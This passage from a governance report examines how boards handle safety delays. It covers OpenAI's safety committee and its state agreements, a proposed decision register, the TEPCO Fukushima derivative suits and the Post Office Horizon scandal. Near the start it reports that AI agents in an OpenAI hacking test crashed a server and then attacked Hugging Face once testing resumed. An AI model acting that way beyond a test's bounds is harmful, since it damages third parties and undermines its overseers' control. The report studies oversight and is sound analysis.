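The committee may still have influenced the delays. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had held up models "many other times" by asking for more information. These requests all came before the summer, but managers who expect them may postpone a model before the committee asks, and nobody would record that as the committee's decision.

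OpenAI's most damaging decisions may have been to continue testing. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed a server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The public does not know who gave the advice in June or whether the committee heard about it.

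### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it later proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control, the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. In October 2025 they accepted a different plan, under which the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation also holds special shares that give it sole power to appoint the company's directors.

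The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These bear most directly on a safety delay:

- On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
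- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
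- Within a year, at least one other foundation director must also be off the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

The committee already had the power to delay launches, which OpenAI granted in September 2024 when its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee, according to Fortune (2024). The agreements make this power harder to remove because OpenAI must warn California before any material change to it. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", while ordinary company law gives outsiders no such representative. Neither state's attorney general has a right to approve releases.

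These terms are much stronger than anything Canada has published about its C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, although neither state paid for them. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted their agreement. A government investing in a developer has similar leverage before it signs but much less afterwards.

Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls its control "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave and that he was back within five days. The board had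 the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, much like Blue Bell's board when it tried to limit its chief executive's role. Kolter's testimony is better evidence of influence, though he also said that nobody had resisted the committee's requests, and the committee's power has not yet been seriously tested in public.

In September 2026 Kolter was still the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, had any dedicated staff. Two new directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and such customers may want a model released before it is safe.

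The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He previously led research at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions. The foundation says he will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to fill the extra seat that the attorneys general required. Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also means the government's testers lose one of their best-known experts.

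### What Delaware's statute protects

The rule that directors consider only the mission is specific to OpenAI. Other public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, follow Delaware's general statute, which requires directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Section 365 protects directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve their decision. This protection is close to the business judgment rule, but directors do not have to show how helping outsiders will eventually benefit shareholders.

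Few people can sue to enforce the balance. Directors owe no separate duty to members of the public, so a potential victim cannot sue. Section 367 leaves enforcement to shareholders who reach the 2% threshold, which at OpenAI's March valuation means shares worth about $17 billion. The foundation owns enough, but it would be suing directors it had appointed. Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors could also sue, though they profit from an early release.

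A stock market listing would change this. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain. The lower ownership threshold for listed companies would then let a pension fund with $2 million of shares bring a claim. The fund would probably win a court order rather than damages, because most charters exempt directors from damages for lesser breaches, and the statute does not treat a failure to balance competing interests as disloyal unless the charter says so.

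The statute requires directors to weigh shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's charter forbids them to do so on safety. The California agreement relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. A shareholder who lost money through a long delay could argue that a charter cannot remove a statutory duty. Investors who bought shares after October 2025 knew about the charter's rule, which weakens their complaint but does not settle whether a charter can do this.

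It is also hard to tell whether directors obey the rule. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" because of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but carelessness could explain the attack just as well as greed. Only a record of the directors' reasons would show whether they had weighed money against safety.

### A decision register

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose such a record. A company would fill in a register before each important decision and add the result later. Each entry would cover:

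1. who supplied the evidence;
2. who challenged the decision, and what they said;
3. who made the decision;
4. whether the company could still stop or undo it;
5. what happened afterwards.

An independent supervisor inside the laboratory would read the whole entry. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not those who objected, so that junior staff could object safely. An entry's contents could be secret, but never its existence. If a decision turned out badly, reviewers would judge the process rather than the result, much as courts do under the business judgment rule.

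Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that any company's account of its controls should include at least a named decision-maker, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop work that the company has used or tested. OpenAI's August posts meet most of these requirements, since they give dates and measurable targets and the company did stop work, but they don't name a decision-maker.

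The register would be most useful for decisions that OpenAI did not announce. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to include earlier decisions, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. An entry for 27 June would have shown who thought the hacking test could continue and whether anyone disagreed. A register that listed only delays would omit such decisions and make a company look more careful than it is.

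Another proposal is for laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two times can give a warning sign, but it does not measure safety. The proposal is aimed at "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before it has resolved important questions about the last one. OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced its final assessment of the current version. An independent reviewer could check whether the company had finished that assessment before restarting the run.

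The strongest objection is that people whose names are on a decision will choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and they admit that judging the process only reduces the problem. Lawyers may also object that a register would give shareholders and victims ready evidence after an incident, though the same evidence would also protect directors who acted sensibly.

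The proposal is also untested in AI. It draws on fifty older practices, including bank supervision and flight recorders, but by the paper's own account, the theory behind it does not prove it would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies adopted the proposal. Still, a company could try a register cheaply, without slowing its work or waiting for a new law.

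### A compulsory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and regard the unusual structures these companies invented as full of conflicts. A legal requirement would at least prevent the situation at Boeing, where no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety.

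A committee does little if it fails to report to the full board, as happened at SolarWinds. OpenAI's committee matters because it can halt a release and its chair is not a director of the company. A useful law would require both features and a staff for the committee. It would also have to apply beyond startups to cover companies such as China Telecom, which builds its models in a research institute.

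### What a state-backed developer could adopt

Any state-backed developer could start a decision register immediately, and a government could make one a condition of funding. In China, a register might protect managers from personal liability, because Yunnan's liability rules can exempt someone who recorded a reservation about a collective decision. The register would preserve proof of that reservation.

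A safety committee with the power to halt a release would also fit most legal systems. Canada could ask Cohere to create one by contract. The supervisory board of a German stock corporation cannot run the company, but it can require that certain kinds of transaction have the board's consent, and these could include major releases. The committee's members should be independent of the government. If a ministry held the veto, it might count as the company's owner under the OECD's guidelines, and ministers would have to defend every release. Humain would need to find outsiders, because a committee drawn from its present board would consist mostly of officials.

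The rule that directors ignore shareholders' money on safety questions would be harder to copy. When the state is a shareholder, some of that money is public, and officials would have to explain to auditors why they agreed to disregard it. A published safety objective could justify this at a company that the state owns outright. If the company also had private investors, they would have to accept the rule too. Investors still valued OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars after it adopted the rule, which might help a European government argue that a private investor would accept the same terms.

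A public auditor who reviewed a safety delay would need to see:

- the test results and the estimates of cost and risk, as they stood on the day of the decision;
- the names of the people who decided, and any interests they had declared;
- the objections, and the answers to them;
- the condition for ending the delay, and the evidence that the company met it;
- the warnings after which the company chose to carry on.

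An auditor could confirm several dates and most of the triggers for the delays from OpenAI's posts. The company has published neither the revenue it lost nor an estimate of the harm it avoided, so nobody outside it could judge whether the August pause avoided enough harm to justify the lost revenue. Auditors can check that an estimate existed before the decision, that its author was qualified, and that someone other than the managers responsible for the launch confirmed the fix. They can do this without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

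### The three-month delay at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI faces the decision in the standard example. The delay costs the company $200 million and avoids expected losses of $60 million for the company and $240 million for outsiders.

OpenAI's directors cannot count the $200 million, or the $60 million to the extent that it is a loss to shareholders. That leaves the $240 million of harm to outsiders, so they should wait. Taken literally, the rule would make them wait at any risk above zero, because a delay would seem to have no downside. But the mission limits how long they can wait, because a three-month delay also keeps people from benefiting from the model during that time.

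The standard example leaves out those benefits. If they are worth $60 million more to users than the price they pay (an invented figure), OpenAI's directors should wait when the risk is above 0.5% ($60 million divided by $12 billion). The threshold for society as a whole would be about 1.7%, because it must also include the company's revenue and losses. At a risk of 1%, the directors would have to wait even though a release would be better for society overall. The rule makes them too cautious, as it does a government with a small stake, because both ignore most of the cost of waiting.

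Directors could get around the rule by arguing that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, which would let them consider the $200 million after all. Sometimes this would be true, since a company short of money might have to cut its safety research. The argument is less plausible for a company that could easily raise the money elsewhere. If the minutes showed that the directors had simply weighed sales against safety, California could take OpenAI to court for breaking the agreement.

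The committee could also stop the release. The foundation would bear about 26% of the delay's $140 million net cost, or $36 million. That is trivial compared with its stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. But if news of the delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. The committee should ignore that loss too, because the rule also binds its members.

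A register entry for the delay could be short:

| Entry | What OpenAI would record |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The safety team's report, the 2% estimate and how the team reached it |
| Challenge | The head of sales objects that customers will go to a competitor; the safety team replies |
| Decision | The name of the person who decided, the date and the reasons |
| Possibility of reversal | OpenAI can end the delay on any day, but cannot undo an incident |
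| Outcome | Whether the fix worked, who confirmed it and how much revenue the company lost |

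## TEPCO: a postponed safety measure before the courts

In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The company kept the plant running while it asked for more research, whereas OpenAI stopped some of its work while it investigated a danger. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its power, which led to meltdowns in three reactors. TEPCO was a private, listed company at the time. The Japanese state took control a year later, when the company could not pay for the damage.

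In a derivative suit over the 2008 decision, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned that order in 2025, finding that they owed nothing.

### The warning and the decision

In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published an assessment of the sea floor east of Japan. According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment, the Headquarters concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, with a large tsunami, could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole stretch and 6% for any particular part.

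These numbers were based on three earthquakes in 400 years, none known to have happened off Fukushima. The Cabinet Office, which plans for disasters, would have preferred that the assessment not be published, and had a sentence added about the limits of the data. In 2003 the headquarters rated its confidence in the location and the probability as C ("somewhat low") on a scale from A to D.

TEPCO designed its defences with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that assumed no such earthquakes off Fukushima. In August 2002 the nuclear regulator asked the company to calculate what the new assessment would mean for the plant. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator later accepted his proposal to deal with the assessment in a longer research project.

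TEPCO finally had the calculation done in 2008, after the regulator ordered a new check of earthquake safety. The calculated tsunami height was up to 15.7 metres. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high. Their electrical equipment was on the ground floor or in the basement, and the buildings had no protection against a wave that reached them.

On 10 June 2008, the engineers explained this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and told him that TEPCO could not ignore the assessment, because scientists who supported it would be reviewing the plant's safety. Keeping the water out would take either a wall about 10 metres high on the site or a wall of about 3 metres and a breakwater at sea. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the society of civil engineers to study the question first. His staff expected a revised method in about three years. A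 paper they showed to other power companies also proposed taking whatever measures were possible in the meantime, but TEPCO took none.

### What the alternatives would have cost

A government inquiry into the accident later reported that Muto had heard the sea defences would cost an estimated tens of billions of yen and take about four years. A shutdown would have cost far more. The High Court expected TEPCO to close the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant too, since the same calculation showed water reaching its main buildings. Together, the plants met about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost ¥0.4 to ¥0.6 per kilowatt-hour, and fuel for thermal power stations cost ¥6.9 to ¥11.2. The plants generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so replacing that output with thermal power would have added roughly ¥400 billion to ¥700 billion a year to fuel costs.

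Whether any of this was worth the money depended on which risk estimate TEPCO believed. A 2004 study for the company had put the annual chance of a 10-metre tsunami at just under 1 in 100,000. In the table, the assumed cost of a flood to TEPCO is ¥13.3 trillion, the damages in the 2022 judgment.

| Chance of a flood | Expected loss per year | Sea defences | Shutdown of both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
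| 6% in 30 years (government assessment) | About ¥27 billion | Pay for themselves within a few years | Costs far more than it saves |
| 1 in 100,000 a year (TEPCO's study) | About ¥0.13 billion | Cost more than they save | Costs far more than it saves |

The 6% is too high for this purpose, because the 15.7-metre estimate was for an earthquake in the worst place for the plant, and a similar earthquake elsewhere might not have flooded it. The lower figure was probably too low. A new version of the study, which reached TEPCO just after the accident, put the risk of a 10-metre wave nearly ten times higher. With estimates that far apart, asking for more research was reasonable, but the research would take years, and the plant would be exposed throughout.

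Japanese law brought TEPCO's interests closer to the public's than those of most companies, because a nuclear operator must compensate victims without limit, even if it was not at fault. In practice, TEPCO's net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion set the limit, and the state had to finance the rest.

### Japan's business judgment rule

Japanese directors owe their company the care of a good manager. The Companies Act contains no business judgment rule, but the courts have developed one. In 2010 the Supreme Court cleared the directors of Apamanshop, a property company, who had bought out a subsidiary's minority shareholders for about five times one valuation of the shares. It held that directors breach their duty only if the process or the content of their decision was markedly unreasonable.

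Japanese courts therefore review both what directors decided and how they decided it, although they give directors wide discretion. Shareholders have to prove only negligence, not the bad faith required in a Delaware claim over ignored warnings.

The High Court's reasoning in the TEPCO case was much like applying the rule, though the court did not mention it by name. It weighed how severe an accident could be against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, in light of what people knew at the time, and found that it could not call Muto's decision unreasonable. But the court decided the case mainly on whether the directors could have foreseen the tsunami, since directors cannot be negligent about a danger they had no adequate reason to expect.

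### Two answers to the same warning

In November 2011 the shareholders asked TEPCO's auditors to sue the directors, and in March 2012 they filed the suit themselves, according to *News Watch*, a column in the newsletter of CNIC, an anti-nuclear group. They raised their claim to ¥22 trillion in 2017, according to the Tokyo High Court's judgment. They could easily claim so much because the court fee for a derivative suit in Japan is ¥13,000 whatever the amount.

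*The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit* (Kaido, 2022), the main English account of the District Court's judgment, is by the shareholders' own lawyer. It is partisan, but the High Court's summary confirms the result and the main reasoning.

| | District Court, July 2022 | High Court, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the directors had to foresee | A tsunami that could cause a severe accident | Any tsunami above 10 metres, with enough certainty to justify a shutdown |
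| The 2002 assessment | Reliable enough to require protective measures | Worth respecting, but not strong enough to require a shutdown |
| Asking for more study | Had some justification | Not unreasonable |
| Doing nothing in the meantime | A breach of duty | No breach, because nothing showed that the danger was urgent |
| Making the buildings watertight | Possible before the accident | Not a realistic measure by itself |
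| Damages | ¥13.3 trillion from four executives | None |

The District Court trusted the assessment because a national government body had brought together many of the country's leading researchers, who discussed it at three levels of committee. The judges thought directors should not dismiss such a conclusion as if it were one scientist's opinion.

The judges accepted that Muto could ask for a study, but not that he could leave the plant unprotected for years while he waited for the answer. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors and sealed the rooms that held important equipment. Kaido says that other nuclear sites had already taken such measures. The presiding judge, Yoshihide Asakura, said that TEPCO's tsunami measures "fundamentally lacked safety awareness", according to Kyodo News' *Ex-TEPCO execs found liable for damages over Fukushima nuclear crisis* (2022).

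The court also held the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, liable. At a meeting they attended in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked who these people were or why they thought so. A fifth defendant, Akio Komori, escaped liability because his breach came too late for protective works to be ready by March 2011.

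The High Court reached the opposite result because it took a different view of what the directors would have had to order. It reasoned that if they had good reason to expect a tsunami above 10 metres, the wave might come on any day, including during the building works. They could not responsibly have run the plant in the meantime, so their duty would have been to shut it down. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including people who would pay more for electricity.

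The assessment did not meet that standard. The judges noted its C grades and that the government's disaster council and Fukushima prefecture had not used it in their own plans. The regulator had not insisted on it either. Other power companies accepted Muto's plan, and none of TEPCO's engineers thought the danger was urgent. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court found the predictions were not "pressing data".

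Some of this evidence is weaker than the High Court judged it to be. In a 2008 survey, eight earthquake experts weighed where such an earthquake could occur, and on average gave 67.5% of the weight to answers that included the sea off Fukushima, though part of that was for a weaker kind of earthquake. Other companies' silence is also poor evidence that waiting was safe, because they faced the same costs as TEPCO. Before one of them went along with the plan, its staff asked whether it was all right to put things off like this. If each company can justify waiting by pointing to the others, an entire industry can ignore a warning without any board being at fault. The same could happen among AI developers, who watch one another in much the same way.

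The High Court's rejection of cheaper measures is the most doubtful part of its judgment. It argued that power companies at the time tried to keep water off the site altogether, so TEPCO would have started with walls, and that doors alone could not have dealt with water more than 5 metres deep. This may be correct as engineering. But the court also made the directors' duty depend on the most expensive response. Under that approach, the worse an accident could be, the more drastic the response, and the stronger the warning has to be before directors must do anything. Directors could instead respond to a weaker warning with a cheaper measure, which takes much less evidence to justify.

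The best argument for the High Court's result is that the cheaper measures might have failed. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011 was far larger than the one in the assessment. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable to victims of the accident. JAIF, a nuclear industry association, reports that the dispute concerned both whether the assessment was reliable and whether the accident was preventable. The majority thought that defences built for the 15.7-metre estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami. If the same was true of watertight doors, the directors may have breached their duty without causing the loss. The High Court did not have to decide this, because it found no breach.

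The shareholders also claimed that the directors had failed to set up a proper system for managing risk. The High Court rejected this claim because the shareholders had not explained what the system should have been.

The judges added that the ruling applied to what directors could have known before 2011. They wrote that the law should now move towards a stricter duty that requires less specific evidence of danger, because earthquake science is unlikely ever to predict such tsunamis precisely. A nuclear company's directors could therefore lose a similar case today. It is unclear whether the stricter duty would extend to other industries with rare but disastrous accidents.

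### The acquittals and the pending appeal

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the accident, but a citizens' panel overruled them and forced a trial of Katsumata, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, another former vice-president. CNIC reports that the charges of professional negligence covered the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court (2023) upheld the acquittals. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended his case. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the appeals against the other two acquittals. Masahide Maeda (2025), an emeritus professor of law, considers that decision a predictable application of Japan's existing law on negligence.

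The shareholders said after the 2025 judgment that they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A win would settle the legal standard but recover only a tiny part of the money, because four people could not pay ¥13.3 trillion.

### TEPCO under state control

In July 2012 a public fund put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and received just over half of the votes. The fund is now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. It can convert shares to raise its stake above two thirds of the votes, enough to change TEPCO's articles of incorporation or approve a merger by itself. A nominating committee with a majority of outside directors chooses the candidates for the board. Shareholders then vote on them, so the fund can accept or reject any candidate.

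The fund also places officials and staff at TEPCO, and TEPCO needs the fund's consent for any reorganisation. The fund and TEPCO together write a business plan that ministers approve. The *Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), approved on 26 January 2026, requires TEPCO to put compensation and the clean-up of Fukushima ahead of its electricity business. This is the kind of public objective the OECD recommends, because it is published and the private shareholders can read it.

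The plan also shows how far TEPCO is from repaying the public. By the end of 2025 it had paid victims about ¥11.65 trillion, according to the company's compensation figures (2026), mostly with money the state had advanced. TEPCO is supposed to provide about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and for dismantling the ruined plant, but it averaged ¥427 billion between 2017 and 2024. The state also hopes to recover ¥4 trillion of decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. The company would have to be worth about ¥7.5 trillion for the sale to raise that much, and according to the plan, there is no clear way to reach that value.

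TEPCO's remaining source of nuclear income is Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant with seven reactors on the opposite coast. Press reports usually put the gain from restarting one of the larger reactors at about ¥100 billion a year. The state therefore has a financial interest in a restart, but according to the plan, even two restarted reactors would not fundamentally repair TEPCO's finances. The company still depends on public money and announced further payments from the fund in August, September, October and November 2026.

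### The ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and the restart

The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced the old regulator in 2012, is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2021 it found serious security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and many intruder detectors had been broken for long periods without adequate replacements. That April the authority banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented it from running the reactors. The authority lifted the ban in December 2023, after thousands of hours of inspections and a review of whether TEPCO was fit to operate a nuclear plant.

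The state held more than half of TEPCO's votes throughout these failures and had its own people inside the company. Ownership did not prevent them, just as it did not uncover the ignition defect at General Motors. But the case is encouraging about the conflict between owning a company and regulating it, because a state regulator stopped a state-controlled company from earning money that the state wanted back. The cost of the ban is hard to estimate, since TEPCO also had unfinished safety work and lacked local consent for a restart.

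No law gives local governments a veto over a restart, but by convention power companies wait for their agreement. According to CNIC's account of the decision in Niigata prefecture, more than 143,000 people signed a petition for a referendum, which the prefectural assembly rejected in April 2025. The governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, instead held public hearings, met the mayors of all 30 municipalities and commissioned an opinion poll. He agreed to the restart in November, and the assembly backed him in December.

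TEPCO started reactor 6 on 21 January 2026, shut it down within days because of an alarm in the equipment that moves the control rods, and restarted it in February. TEPCO had heavy debts and a state owner that wanted the income, but it still stopped the reactor for a fairly minor fault. Years of attention from the regulator and the public probably made that decision easier.

TEPCO restarted reactor 6 before reactor 7 because of a safety deadline. Each reactor must have backup facilities for severe accidents, including terrorist attacks, by a fixed date or stop running. TEPCO could not finish reactor 7's facilities by its October 2025 deadline and postponed them to August 2029. Reactor 6 has until September 2029. In November 2026, TEPCO revised the construction schedule again. Under such a rule, the board does not have to argue about how likely an attack is. If the facilities are late, the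 reactor must stop, and shareholders cannot blame the directors for the lost income.

### The three-month delay in Japan

Suppose a Japanese developer faces the decision in the standard example. A delay would cost $200 million and remove a 2% risk of an incident that would cost the company $3 billion and outsiders $12 billion.

Directors who chose to wait would almost certainly not be held liable, even though waiting costs the company $140 million on balance. A court would have to find their decision markedly unreasonable, which is unlikely if they had read the safety report and explained how the delay served the company.

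If the board released the model and the incident happened, a court following either TEPCO judgment would ask where the 2% came from and would not treat the number as decisive. Under the High Court's approach, it would then ask whether the evidence was strong enough to justify withholding the model. An estimate from the company's own engineers, with no similar incident to compare it with, would probably fail that test, especially if competitors were releasing similar models and the regulator had not objected. Under the District Court's approach, it would ask whether the estimate was credible and, if so, what the directors did about it.

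The difference matters most when the company has a cheaper option. Suppose it could release the model on time with its riskiest feature switched off for three months. This would cost $20 million in lost sales and reduce the risk from 2% to 0.5% (these figures are invented).

| Choice | Cost | Expected loss avoided, company | Expected loss avoided, outsiders | Balance for the company | Balance for everyone |
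|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off the feature | $20 million | $45 million | $180 million | +$25 million | +$205 million |
| Delay the whole model | $200 million | $60 million | $240 million | −$140 million | +$100 million |

Switching off the feature is best for both the company and the public. A board that considered only a full delay would reject it and release everything, which is the worst choice for the public and leaves the company $25 million worse off than switching off the feature would. Under the District Court's reasoning, the directors would be liable for overlooking that option. Under the High Court's reasoning, they might avoid liability if the judges decided that a truly dangerous model should not be on sale at all and that the evidence did not justify keeping this one off the market.

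The board might also release the model and commission an outside study of the 2%. Muto's decision shows the weakness of this option, because the company would be taking the risk before it knew how large the risk was. If the study took six months, the fix would be ready three months before the results. A two-week study before the release would cost about $30 million in delayed sales and could still change the decision.

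Japanese law also lets shareholders act before an AI model is released. Those who have held shares for six months can ask a court to stop directors from breaching their duties if the breach would cause the company irreparable harm. Such orders are hard to get in practice. In a judgment published on the Courts in Japan website, a court refused to stop the directors of another power company, Hokuriku Electric, from restarting two reactors. An AI developer's shareholders would have only a few weeks to persuade a judge, probably without seeing the safety team's report.

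## The Post Office: a faulty computer system in a state-owned company

The British government owned the Post Office throughout the Horizon scandal, whereas the Japanese state took control of TEPCO only after its accident. Horizon, the accounting system in the Post Office's branches, sometimes showed cash shortfalls that did not exist, and the company prosecuted people who ran the branches for theft. The board kept defending the system for years, partly to protect the company's finances.

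### One shareholder with a seat on the board

The business secretary, a government minister, holds the shares in the Post Office, which makes the government "the single shareholder" (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*). UK Government Investments (UKGI), a Treasury-owned company, looks after the shares for the minister. An official from UKGI or its predecessor has sat on the Post Office's board since 2012. The permanent secretary, the civil servant who heads the business department, is also the department's *accounting officer* and answers personally to Parliament for its spending.

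The government therefore had a nominee director present when the board discussed Horizon. But when members of parliament (MPs) asked about the system, ministers usually replied that it was an operational matter for the company. The OECD recommends this kind of autonomy for state-owned companies, but here it meant that the government, the only shareholder, left the Post Office to handle complaints about itself.

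The Post Office would have struggled to cover the cost of being wrong about Horizon. It relied on subsidies to keep unprofitable branches open, and ministers wanted it to need less subsidy each year. In November 2013 they promised another £640 million for the three years from 2015.

### Horizon and the prosecutions

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system from the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, across the country in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the branches. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office made them pay it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. It could do so without involving the police or the public prosecutor.

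Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some killed themselves. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions instead of waiting for individual appeals.

By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Taxpayers have funded nearly all of the payments. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that Fujitsu had still not said how much it would contribute or when, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

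### 2013: the outside review and the unreliable witness

In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to examine Horizon. In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no system-wide problem. But it disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches, and it criticised how the Post Office investigated shortfalls.

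A week later, on 15 July, the company received more serious news from Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled its prosecutions. Clarke wrote that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the Post Office, had known about defects in Horizon and had not disclosed them to the courts. He advised the company not to use Jenkins as an expert again and said it should have told some convicted people about the defects.

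The board met the next day. Susan Crichton, the company's general counsel (its chief lawyer), waited outside to discuss the review, but the directors did not call her in. The minutes record that the directors feared claims for wrongful prosecution and thought managers had handled the review badly. Nobody knows whether Crichton would have mentioned the previous day's advice.

Alice Perkins, the chair, and Paula Vennells, the chief executive, told the public inquiry that they did not see Clarke's advice at the time. But Vennells mentioned a concern about disclosure and an "unsafe witness" in an email to Perkins that autumn, so both knew roughly what the problem was, even if neither had read the advice. The Post Office stopped using Jenkins as a witness, but the convicted subpostmasters' lawyers did not get the advice until 2020.

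The company had a financial reason to keep quiet, because an admission would have brought appeals and compensation claims. The timing would also have been awkward for the government, which was about to sell Royal Mail, the Post Office's former parent, and was settling the next subsidy. In September 2013 Vennells had a reference to Horizon removed from the prospectus for the sale, and told Perkins that she had earned her keep. She defended the change at the inquiry, but it shows that the company's leaders were thinking about how Horizon would look to investors.

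### 2015: the end of the independent investigation

In August 2013 the Post Office opened a mediation scheme. About 150 subpostmasters applied, and Second Sight investigated their cases. A retired appeal judge, Sir Anthony Hooper, chaired the group that supervised the work. From 2014 a board committee also oversaw it. Its members included Perkins, Vennells and Richard Callard, the government's nominee.

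The applicants asked for much more than the company had expected to pay. Second Sight wanted to see the prosecution files and asked about unexplained surpluses in the company's own accounts. If the shortfalls were false, the money subpostmasters had paid to cover them could have ended up in the Post Office's profits. Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) criticises the company for noting the profit instead of asking why the numbers did not add up.

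In March 2015 the Post Office closed Hooper's group and gave Second Sight notice. It said it had finished its own investigation of every case and would still offer mediation to applicants without a conviction. The decision limited the cost of the scheme and the risk of large payments. A company that depends partly on subsidy should refuse invalid claims, but only after finding out which ones are invalid, and the Post Office had just dismissed the investigators who were doing that work.

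The next chair, Tim Parker, had a chance to correct this. At a minister's request, he commissioned a review by the barrister Jonathan Swift, who reported in February 2016 that important questions remained open. One was whether Fujitsu could change a branch's records remotely. If it could, a shortfall might not be the subpostmaster's doing. Parker did not show the report to the other directors, because the company's lawyers had advised him to keep it confidential. That June, after subpostmasters had begun to sue, the company stopped running the follow-up work as a separate project. Parker told the inquiry that he should have shared the report.

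Companies normally keep legal advice confidential so that their opponents cannot see it. At the Post Office, confidentiality also kept the advice from the directors who needed it. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its lawyers commissioned the safety tests and then restricted the results to keep them out of court.

### 2019: the lawsuit and the attempt to remove the judge

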